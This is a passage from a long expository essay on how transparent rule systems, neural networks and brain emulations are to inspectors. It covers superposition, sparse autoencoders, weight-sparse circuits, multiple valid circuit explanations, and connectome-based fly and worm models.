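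Suppose a network has only two neurons to represent three features of a picture. A dog adds (1, 0) to their activations, a car adds (0, 1) and a flower adds (1, 1). The next layer calculates a dog score by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1, a car score by subtracting neuron 1 from neuron 2, and a flower score by adding the two neurons and subtracting 1. It replaces any negative score with 0.

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dog score | Car score | Flower score |
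|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flower | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network identifies each object correctly if it appears alone. It mistakes a dog beside a car for a flower, but if such pictures are rare, this adds little to its overall error, and the network uses one fewer neuron. An inspector who studies only neuron 1 finds that it responds to both dogs and flowers, which have no sensible name in common. A network with thousands of neurons can represent many more patterns that interfere only slightly with one another.

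If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, larger networks might have clearer neurons. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine image classifiers. The smallest, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million parameters and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked 767 units at random, each a neuron or a similar component. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images activated it more.

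More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80 percent of the time for every network, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Network size, training data and architecture made no practically relevant difference, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. Images that the researchers generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped less than photographs.

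Even the 80 percent figure overstates how well participants could predict a unit's response, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme images. The test also covered only what makes a unit respond, so a participant could get every answer right without knowing what the network does with the response.

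### Looking for better units

If the features are patterns across neurons, an inspector should perhaps study those patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find them. It turns the first network's activations into a longer list of numbers, typically with millions of entries, and then approximately reconstructs the activations from that list. Training penalises poor reconstructions and the use of many non-zero numbers at once, so each entry tends to stand for a pattern that occurs as a whole. Researchers name an entry by looking at the inputs that make it non-zero.

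In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with three entries could learn one for each object, and each entry would have a clear name. But it could reconstruct the activations (1, 1) with either the flower entry alone or the dog and car entries together. It would use the flower entry because its penalty favours using fewer entries. The activations (1, 1) also represent a flower in this network, but the autoencoder's choice depends on its penalty and might not match another network's computation. Gao and colleagues similarly criticise explanations that rely on learned units, writing that these may reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions as well as the network's own mechanisms.

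Better units do not necessarily have simpler connections, either. Gao and colleagues describe a method that explains behaviour with thousands of autoencoder features and hundreds of thousands of connections between them. The method behind Anthropic's study of how Claude adds numbers produces much clearer diagrams, but only for one prompt at a time. The connections that hold across all prompts are too noisy to interpret. An inspector can therefore know what a unit represents without knowing how it affects other units in general.

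### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the connections simpler from the start. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many others.

They then looked for the part of the model that did each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They froze as many components as possible at their average activation while keeping the model good at the task. The components left unfrozen are called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers froze only the components in the circuit, the sparse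 model did much worse at the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One channel detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, the model uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the second channel's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Because the average depends on the length of the text, two opening brackets in 20 words give the same result as one in 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would get a nested list wrong if the list was long enough, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly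 predicting a surprising failure supports an explanation much more strongly than plausibility alone.

The researchers chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because these seemed simple, and each took about a day. The results also depend on knowing the task in advance. Four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only nine of them. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283, and components the researchers left out of the explanation add another 1,217. They write that this circuit would probably be hard to trace without examples of the task. Some components, but not all, had the same meaning on all kinds of code, and concepts in more complex tasks were still spread over several components.

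A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one and learned to translate between their activations. Changing the type of quotation mark in the sparse model then made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark. They consider these results preliminary.

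In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked, without requiring a known task, whether a single weight has a meaning that holds across all the text a model was built to predict. They deleted one weight at a time, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. For example, deleting one weight had the most effect on predictions at the words "import" and "from".

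To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (error with the weight partly restored − normal error) / (error with the weight deleted − normal error).

If deleting a weight raises the error by 0.0004, and restoring it only in the places the description covers leaves the error 0.0001 above normal, the restoration has removed 75 percent of the increase, just enough to pass. Restoring the weight everywhere else must remove no more than 25 percent, and the description may apply to at most half of the text. These conditions prevent a description from passing by being vague.

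The researchers tested a sample of non-zero weights from four models. The last column below counts only weights whose descriptions passed reliably across ten new pieces of text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
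| Ordinary, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they provide the clearest evidence that sparsity helps. The difference is large, but even in the best model, 85 percent of the non-zero weights have no reliable description. Some of these weights may have meanings that the test cannot express, since its descriptions cover only nearby words. The percentages also depend partly on which language model writes the descriptions. Switching to another one changed the share of weights that passed by up to about 30 percentage points, though the four models being tested stayed in the same order.

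Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in these sparse models have explanations. But they count the zeros, which are trivially interpretable because they do nothing. About 99 percent of the weights in the Python model are zero, so about 99 percent would count as explained even if nobody had explained any weight that affects the output.

The researchers also caution that their descriptions show when a weight matters, not what it computes. For example, the nine incoming weights of a neuron that detects numbers had different descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. An inspector still has to combine all nine to know what the neuron does with a particular number.

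Drori, who trained the two story models, has also warned that weight-sparse circuits may be "interpretable yet unfaithful", meaning that a readable circuit may not be how the full model does the task. Gao and colleagues accept that their test cannot settle this. A circuit may do the task when the rest of the model is held at its average values, but in normal use the rest is active and may contribute in other ways.

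### What the criterion has to say about interactions

In both MYCIN and the sparse networks that Gao and colleagues studied, knowing what the parts meant was not enough to know what the system would do. MYCIN's conditions had names from the beginning, but Clancey still had to work out how they controlled one another. Gao and colleagues started with a complete list of connections and had to work out what the components stood for.

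Lipton's definition does not specify how much of the rest of the model a reader may consult when explaining a part. If the reader may consult none of it, the third hollyhock rule and the neuron's weight of 2 both fail. If the reader may consult all of it, both pass, and so might any part of any model that someone has fully understood. To be consistent, the criterion has to specify what else a reader must know to explain each part correctly. For the price per bathroom, the reader needs to know only that the model adds up its terms. For the third hollyhock rule, the reader needs the two rules above it, and for the weight of 2, the threshold and three other weights. For MYCIN's Rule 86, the reader needs every ordinary rule about whether an organism needs oxygen.

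The reader must also know how the parts combine, since the same hollyhock rules give different answers under different methods of conflict resolution. One test of this knowledge is whether the reader can predict the effect of removing a part. If rule 2 were removed from the hollyhock list, rule 4 would still reject six of the eight combinations that lack deciduous foliage, but the list would wrongly accept the two with both large flowers and a light green stem. To predict these two errors, a reader must know how the rules interact as well as what each rule means by itself.

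Decomposability also depends on which parts an inspector chooses. An inspector could treat the whole hollyhock neuron as one part that means "detects hollyhocks", which would leave no interactions to explain. If each weight is a part instead, "multiplies by 2" describes one clearly, but the inspector has to explain the neuron's behaviour entirely through interactions between the parts. Rules, network features and the biological neurons of an emulation have no natural size in common, and larger parts can always contain hidden interactions. A comparison would therefore have to count how much an inspector needs to know about the parts and their interactions combined.

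## Algorithmic transparency: knowing how the system was made and what procedure it runs

"Algorithmic transparency" can mean knowing how people produced a model or knowing in outline what procedure it follows. An inspector may have either kind of knowledge without being able to work through the model or explain its parts. Lipton uses the term only for knowledge of the learning procedure. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that a machine learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces, and that computer scientists want transparency about both.

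### How the system came to be

Lipton's example of a well-understood learning procedure is the training of a linear model. Training looks for the weights that give the smallest error, and for a linear model people know what shape the error has. Suppose a model predicts y as w times x, and the data are two points: x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 3. The total squared error is

(2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² = 5w² − 16w + 13.

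This is a parabola with its lowest point at w = 1.6. Training that moves downhill in small enough steps will end there, wherever it starts. The same holds for a model with many weights, provided that no feature repeats the others. A price model that received an apartment's size in both square feet and square metres could divide the effect of size between them in infinitely many ways.

Now suppose the model has two layers, so that it multiplies x by a and then by b. Any two weights whose product is 1.6 are equally good, such as 1 and 1.6, or −2 and −0.8. The starting weights determine which pair training finds. If both weights start at 0, training never changes them, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0.

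All these solutions make the same predictions. But real deep networks also have nonlinear steps, and two training runs can produce networks that agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. Lipton writes that nobody understands how the methods for training deep networks work, or can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem. He thinks the guarantee for linear models may give some confidence when software has to retrain a model automatically on new data. But it guarantees only the best fit to the data, and the flu model that gave vaccination a positive weight was also the best fit for its one feature.

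Hand-written rules have no learning procedure in this sense. The nearest equivalent is the training and experience of the people who wrote them, which nobody can inspect.

Programs can also learn rules from data. A common method for learning decision trees picks, at each step, the test that best separates the yes cases from the no cases. Given all sixteen hollyhock combinations, it would test deciduous foliage first and heart-shaped leaves second. Large flowers and a light green stem would then be equally useful, so the next test would depend on how the program breaks ties. Someone who knew the program could predict the whole tree. With thousands of noisy cases, nobody could do this by hand, and changing a few cases could alter an early test and everything below it.

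Some guarantees exist for simple networks too. Creel notes that there are formal results about what perceptrons, an early type of network, can learn, but that these rarely apply to modern deep networks. The standard perceptron training rule is guaranteed to find weights that classify all sixteen hollyhock combinations correctly, though not necessarily 3, 2, 1 and 1.

The makers of a brain emulation would understand how they scanned the brain and fitted the model to it, which would help them judge whether the copy was accurate. But they could not work out from this what the brain had learned, because evolution, development and a lifetime of experience had shaped it before the scan. Lipton says that humans have none of his three forms of transparency, and a faithful copy of a human would have none either.

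### Understanding the training without the result, and the reverse

A spam filter might be a linear model with a separate weight for each of 100,000 words. Its makers could prove that training reaches a unique best solution, which makes the filter algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense. But nobody could hold the whole model in mind, since just reading the weights at one per second would take more than a day.

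Small networks that do modular addition show the reverse. Modular addition keeps only the remainder, as on a clock face, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) compares two procedures that researchers have found in such networks. Both place the numbers around a circle. With twelve numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150.

- The clock procedure adds the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2.
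- The pizza procedure averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle in the direction of 210 degrees. It then doubles that angle to get 420.

The pizza procedure fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. The network therefore uses several circles, each with the numbers spaced differently.

Anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow these procedures, but people found them by studying trained networks, not by deriving them from the training method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) reports that earlier work showed that training settings affect which procedure a network learns, and that one network can contain both. *The Clock and the Pizza* suggests one reason a network might learn the pizza procedure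 rather than the clock procedure. The clock procedure has to multiply its inputs, whereas the pizza procedure only needs absolute values, which are easier for this kind of network to compute.

### Three kinds of knowledge about a finished system

Creel divides knowledge of a computational system into three forms. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the system carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowing how its code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and data involved. She argues that a system can have any of them without the others.

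The pizza procedure was once an example of functional transparency without structural transparency. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that researchers had tried every possible input to one layer of the network and confirmed from the outputs that the layer doubles the angle, but they did not know how it does so.

Creel illustrates run transparency with a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer's memory. Someone could understand the program and its code perfectly and still not know why one set of measurements was wrong.

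The table applies the three forms to the three architectures.

| | Rule system | Neural network | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Interpreter's method clear, overall strategy sometimes unwritten | Clear for a few small tasks | Unknown for nearly all thought |
| Structural | Readable rules, but many interactions in large systems | Short, clear program, but unclear roles for most weights | Clear simulator, but unclear roles for most neurons |
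| Run | Readable trace of rules and facts | Complete record, mostly of unlabelled numbers | Complete record possible in principle, but enormous |

Most of the table's cells are mixed because each architecture combines a program that people wrote with content they may not understand (a set of rules, the weights or a particular brain).

**Functional transparency.** MYCIN's interpreter had a clear method, but its developers never wrote down the diagnostic strategy that Clancey uncovered. Creel describes a similar problem in climate models, where programmers add local fixes that make the model work but have no basis in theory. After enough fixes, the model may no longer follow the algorithm in its documentation. XCON was clearly at risk of this because it was constantly being changed.

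Researchers can state the procedure a neural network has learned for some tasks, such as modular addition or closing a quotation mark, but not for most of what a language model does. With a brain emulation, they could describe how each model neuron updates but not how the brain reaches a decision. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) begin *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by imagining that we had unlimited power to record and alter brain activity. They note that many philosophers and scientists think we would still be far from a good explanation of thought.

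In a large rule system, structural transparency is difficult mainly because of how the rules interact. Errors can also go unnoticed in software that the programmer did not write. Creel cites two standard cosmology packages with numerical integration errors that scientists discovered only when they compared the packages' results.

The parts of a neural network are so small and numerous that a map of them explains little. Creel says one could trace an image through all the neurons of a smaller network and still not know how much each contributed to the answer. The same would be true of a brain emulation, whose model neurons are also much more complicated.

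**Run transparency.** A rule system's trace is short and uses meaningful terms, but it cannot show whether the user's answers were true. Creel gives the example of scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the scores use past arrests, and police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, the scores will be biased in a way that nobody can find by reading the code.

A network's operator can save the input, the weights and every activation, but the same input and weights do not always give exactly the same result. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran three small language models in a low-precision number format and repeated some measurements with a different batch size and without reusing stored calculations. The gap between the scores of two possible answers changed by up to half a point. Creel also counts knowledge of the training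 data as part of this kind of transparency. When Google researchers generated images that a network would recognise as dumbbells, the images included arms, probably because the training photographs often showed someone holding the dumbbell.

With enough storage, an emulation's operator could save its state at every step and replay it. The equivalent of the training data would be the person's whole life, and no complete record of that exists.

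The record of a run is the one thing all three architectures can supply in full, but it covers only what has already happened. To predict what a system will do next, an inspector would need functional transparency, where the three differ most.

### Many explanations of one small network

A system may not have a single algorithm to find, although the first row of the table assumes that it does. For example, the XOR function takes two inputs, A and B, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0.

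Suppose a network has four neurons, which detect "A or B", "A and B", "A without B" and "B without A". It adds the first, third and fourth, subtracts the second, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1. The total is 2 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so the network computes XOR. It still gives the right answer for every input if either the first two neurons or the last two are deleted. Each pair computes XOR by a different method, and it seems arbitrary to call one of them the network's algorithm.

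A trained network can also be ambiguous because the logical function a neuron computes depends on which activations count as true. If a neuron's activation is the number of its two inputs that are 1, a researcher can read it as "or" by counting any activation above 0 as true, or as "and" by counting only 2 as true.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of a network that had learned XOR. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible part of it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with its activations, or more than 45,000 in total.

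They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps. To test a match, they replaced some activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different matches in total.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. The totals count the same algorithm more than once if it appears in different places, so they overstate the number of different algorithms. Even so, neither of the two candidates from the second test can be called "the" algorithm if that means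 the only one that fits.

### Whether the problem affects language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toy models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits that do the same task in the language model GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the model should rate "Ana" as more likely than "Ben". They found one circuit, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, and each did the task perfectly by itself.

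This does not establish that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When the researchers removed the first circuit and left everything else, including more than 90 percent of the second, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one only 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The second circuit apparently works alone but not alongside the rest of the model.

Yavuz left the rest of the model running. The models answered questions such as one about *The Lion King*, for which the correct answer was Scar and an intermediate step was Simba. Replacing the activations of twelve chosen neurons with those from a question about the main character often made a model rank Simba above Scar. In 17 of the 28 cases where this kind of switch occurred, either of two non-overlapping groups of neurons could cause it. Such alternatives were rarer when the model's confidence in its original answer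 was high (4 of 13 cases, compared with 13 of 15), though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

### The reply that good explanations predict

The problem gets worse when there are no limits on how people match algorithms to networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a complicated enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, such mappings passed the activation-swapping test perfectly on the task of choosing between names, even for language models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so the algorithm evidently came from the mapping.

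Geiger and colleagues accept this result but still think some explanations are better than others. In their view, a network may implement many algorithms in a minimal sense, but a good explanation also predicts what the network will do in new situations. They imagine a child who sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the two results, this method should also work with arrows, even if the child has practised only with shapes and faces. A mapping contrived to fit the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect that the method will work with arrows.

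This is the strongest reply to Méloux and colleagues, because it gives a reason to choose between explanations that fit equally well. It also fits the sparse network's bracket circuit, where the best evidence was a successful prediction.

Different explanations may also describe the same algorithm at different levels of detail. McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza procedures are both versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. With the original theorem, one can find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of numbers close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups support.

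However, the common description leaves out a difference between the two procedures. Unlike the clock procedure, the pizza procedure gives weaker support to the right answer when the two inputs are nearly opposite on a circle. To find where a network is most likely to make mistakes, an inspector would need to know which procedure it uses.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) present evidence that different circuits in language models amount to the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five models that were copying sequences of common or rare words. The circuits differed, but connections found with one group of words generally helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

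*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the method of analysis and reached a less reassuring result. Mahale searched GPT-2 for the circuit that chooses between names, using thousands of combinations of published settings, and turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two statements chosen at random differed 73 percent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common to its late layers. Agreement between the circuits' behaviour was also barely above chance.

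When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by where they placed the behaviour, the rate of disagreement fell to 27 percent, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. About a third of his circuits had ten connections, so some may be poor explanations rather than good alternatives. But an inspector using published settings could have reported any of them.

Someone who claims to know a network's algorithm should therefore say how detailed the description is, what kind of mapping connects it to the network, and which new behaviour it has correctly predicted. In principle, the same applies to a rule system, since one could match other algorithms to its internal states too. In practice, its written rules resolve much of the dispute, because the interpreter reads and applies them. The overall strategy behind the rules still has to be inferred, and Clancey's account of MYCIN's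 strategy was an interpretation that he had to support with evidence. An emulation would have no written account of its thinking, so we would have to judge rival explanations by their predictions, as we do for a network.

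## What complete access to a brain emulation reveals

Inspectors of a brain emulation could read and replay its states, and could also activate or silence any neuron to see what changed. Researchers already do this with computer models of worm and fly nervous systems, which provide the best evidence so far about how much understanding such access brings. As with these models, inspectors of an emulation would need to know both how it works and whether it works like the brain it copies. The second question doesn't arise for rule systems or ordinary neural networks, because they aren't copies.

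### From a scanned brain to a running model

To build an emulation, researchers need to know which neurons connect to each other, how strong each synapse is and how each neuron responds to its input. Scanning a dead brain shows the connections clearly but reveals much less about the rest. The usual method, electron microscopy, captures the shapes of cells but little about their molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that it therefore misses the receptors and ion channels that affect how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires.

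Researchers can fill some of these gaps by adjusting the model until it reproduces recordings of the living brain. But nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempts cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. These recordings are usually too slow to catch every spike, the brief electrical pulse that most neurons use to signal. Without recordings, researchers have to infer the missing numbers from the brain's structure, which leaves many of them undetermined.

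Complete maps exist only for small animals:

| Nervous system | Neurons | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete connectomes |
| Male fruit fly | About 166,700 | One complete connectome |
| Mouse brain | About 100 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons |
| Human brain | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked |

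Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, allows 100 bits for each of the 170 trillion synapses in a wiring diagram extracted from such images. The diagram would take up about 2 petabytes, roughly a millionth of the size of the images.

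The same analysis takes an estimate of computing power from the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. If the model divides each neuron into five compartments, simulating one second of human brain activity requires 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is 140,000 times the minimal figure of one operation per synapse, which already made it impossible to work through an emulation by hand. Cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second, so programmers could avoid much of this computation by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Memory would then be the bottleneck, because holding the state of every synapse would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 graphics processors. These calculations are rough, and the analyst used the language model Claude for many of them.

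The figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ leaves out long-term changes in synapses. An emulation without them could not form new memories, and the analysis suggests it might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

A finished model may also fall short of being an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues place models on a scale from pure simulation to full emulation, using features such as the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types, whether synapses change with use, and neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that alters how whole circuits respond. They rated existing models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all ten. They treat accuracy separately, so a model could have all the parts an emulation needs and still predict the real brain badly.

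### Models of worms and flies

The worm has had a published connectome since 1986, and with 302 neurons it should be the easiest animal to emulate. The LessWrong analysis describes the most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, as reproducing basic movements with fixed synapses. The model cannot learn and does not copy any particular worm. The worm has not been fully emulated despite having so few neurons, partly because its neurons also influence one another by routes other than synapses, which a connectome does not show.

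Worm circuits can also be trained to do things that no worm does. *Worm uploaded to a computer and trained to balance a pole* (2018) reports that researchers at TU Wien took the circuit that makes a worm squirm away from touch and trained a simulated version to balance a pole on the tip of the worm's tail. Someone who examined only the trained circuit might reasonably conclude that its purpose was balancing.

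The most informative fly model is surprisingly simple. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled about 127,400 neurons of a fruit fly's brain. They took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from a connectome, and used predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

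dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane and g is the input from recent spikes. The voltage moves toward a level set by the input, at a speed that depends on T (20 milliseconds), while the input fades at a speed that depends on τ (5 milliseconds). When a neuron spikes, it adds 0.275 millivolts to g in each receiving neuron for every synapse between them, or subtracts that amount if it is inhibitory. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and spikes at −45.

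An inspector can use these numbers to work out what a single synapse does. One spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.043 millivolts, roughly 9 milliseconds after the input arrives. To cross the 7-millivolt gap, a resting neuron needs spikes at about 162 synapses at once, or repeated spikes at fewer. The 0.275 is the only number that Shiu and colleagues adjusted. The other numbers came from the connectome or from earlier work on flies.

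They then used their access to the model to study how a fly starts to feed. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons at 200 spikes per second, 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons responded. They activated and then silenced each of the 200 most responsive neurons, one at a time, while monitoring MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis. They found 47 neurons that could drive MN9, 14 of which were also needed for its normal response. These experiments would be hard to do on a living brain.

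To test the model, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and recorded whether the proboscis extended. The model predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four also caused extension. The model was therefore right about 95 percent of the types, but always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 87 percent. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that caused extension, with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers tested, 91 percent agreed with the experiments, or 84 percent excluding these 106.

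One successful prediction was surprising because taste neurons called Ir94e seemed to attract flies to weakly salty food, but in the model they suppressed MN9. Activating them in living flies did reduce feeding on weak sugar. The model also correctly predicted that activating these neurons would not stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, but that activating neurons that detect bitterness would. These results are strong evidence for the model, just as the failure that researchers predicted from the sparse network's bracket circuit is strong evidence for their explanation of that circuit.

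Some of the model's errors may come from its simplifications. Its neurons are all silent until something excites them, so inhibiting one that has no input does nothing. In a real fly, activating a neuron type called Phantom extends the proboscis, perhaps because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron that was holding the response back. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so the model predicted no response. It also made a wrong prediction about a type called Usnea, which may signal with neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the model leaves out.

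### Walking with the wrong brain

Shiu and colleagues compared the activity of particular neurons with experimental results. A more eye-catching test connects a model brain to a simulated body to see whether it behaves like the animal. In early 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. Eon Systems' *Embodied brain emulation* explains that the fly combined a model of the visual system, the model of the whole brain and a published virtual body with 87 joints.

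Two weeks later, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton and colleagues, 2026), a parody with a serious purpose, connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. Worms have no legs, and a worm has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. The researchers connected 148 sensors in the simulated body at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The researchers trained this network to imitate the joint movements of real walking flies, but did not change the worm's connections.

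The resulting creature walked very realistically. The worm network only had to produce signals that varied from one moment of a step to the next, because the trained network could learn which leg command went with each pattern. Brunton and colleagues suggest that a network with random connections would have worked equally well.

Behaviour is evidence for a particular wiring only to the extent that other wirings would fail to produce it. In the feeding model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons drove MN9 in all the simulations with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 simulations with shuffled strengths. The response is therefore good evidence that the real strengths matter. Walking, after this kind of training, is hardly evidence for a particular wiring, because a fly's body can also walk under the control of a worm's nervous system.

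The comparison has weaknesses on both sides. Shuffling all the connection strengths is a drastic change, and a more demanding test would change each neuron's partners while keeping its total input and output the same. Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had not tried a random network. The worm's circuits also produce their own rhythms for wriggling, which the trained network might have used. One reviewer expected the worm's nervous system to do worse at less rhythmic tasks, such as navigating by sight, and asked how anyone could have known that the model was meaningless if it had contained a fly's brain instead of a worm's.

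One test would be to replace the wiring and see whether the behaviour persists. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network might have produced a walking fly if Eon had connected it to the body in the same way. Eon had not published enough detail for others to check this. Shiu conceded that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

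The same problem arose again that September, when Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands to the muscles and signals from the body. Having the cord in the map makes it much easier in principle to simulate the whole loop from sensation to action and back.

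Within days, people were using the map to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a project in which each frame of Doom stimulates the fly's sensory neurons and the resulting activity works the controls. In another, Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find, and reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of them do not complete the loop from sensation to action. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, was trained so heavily on one track that it hardly uses what it sees and cannot play other tracks. Some projects, such as the sphinx, add a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, and that program can do the task without the connectome. Others change the connection strengths through training,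 so the network is no longer the fly's. Mineault considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

### Whether wiring determines activity

Some of these shortcuts exist because a connectome leaves out so much. It records the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the neurons. With the same wiring, these details can determine whether a neuron's activity fades, preserves a record of its input or grows without limit. Suppose that a neuron's only input is a connection to itself, and that at each step its activity is multiplied by a number called its gain. If it starts with an activity of 1 and has a gain of 0.9, its activity falls to about 0.12 after 20 steps. With a gain of 1, it stays at 1 indefinitely. With a gain of 1.1, it rises to about 6.7 after 20 steps.

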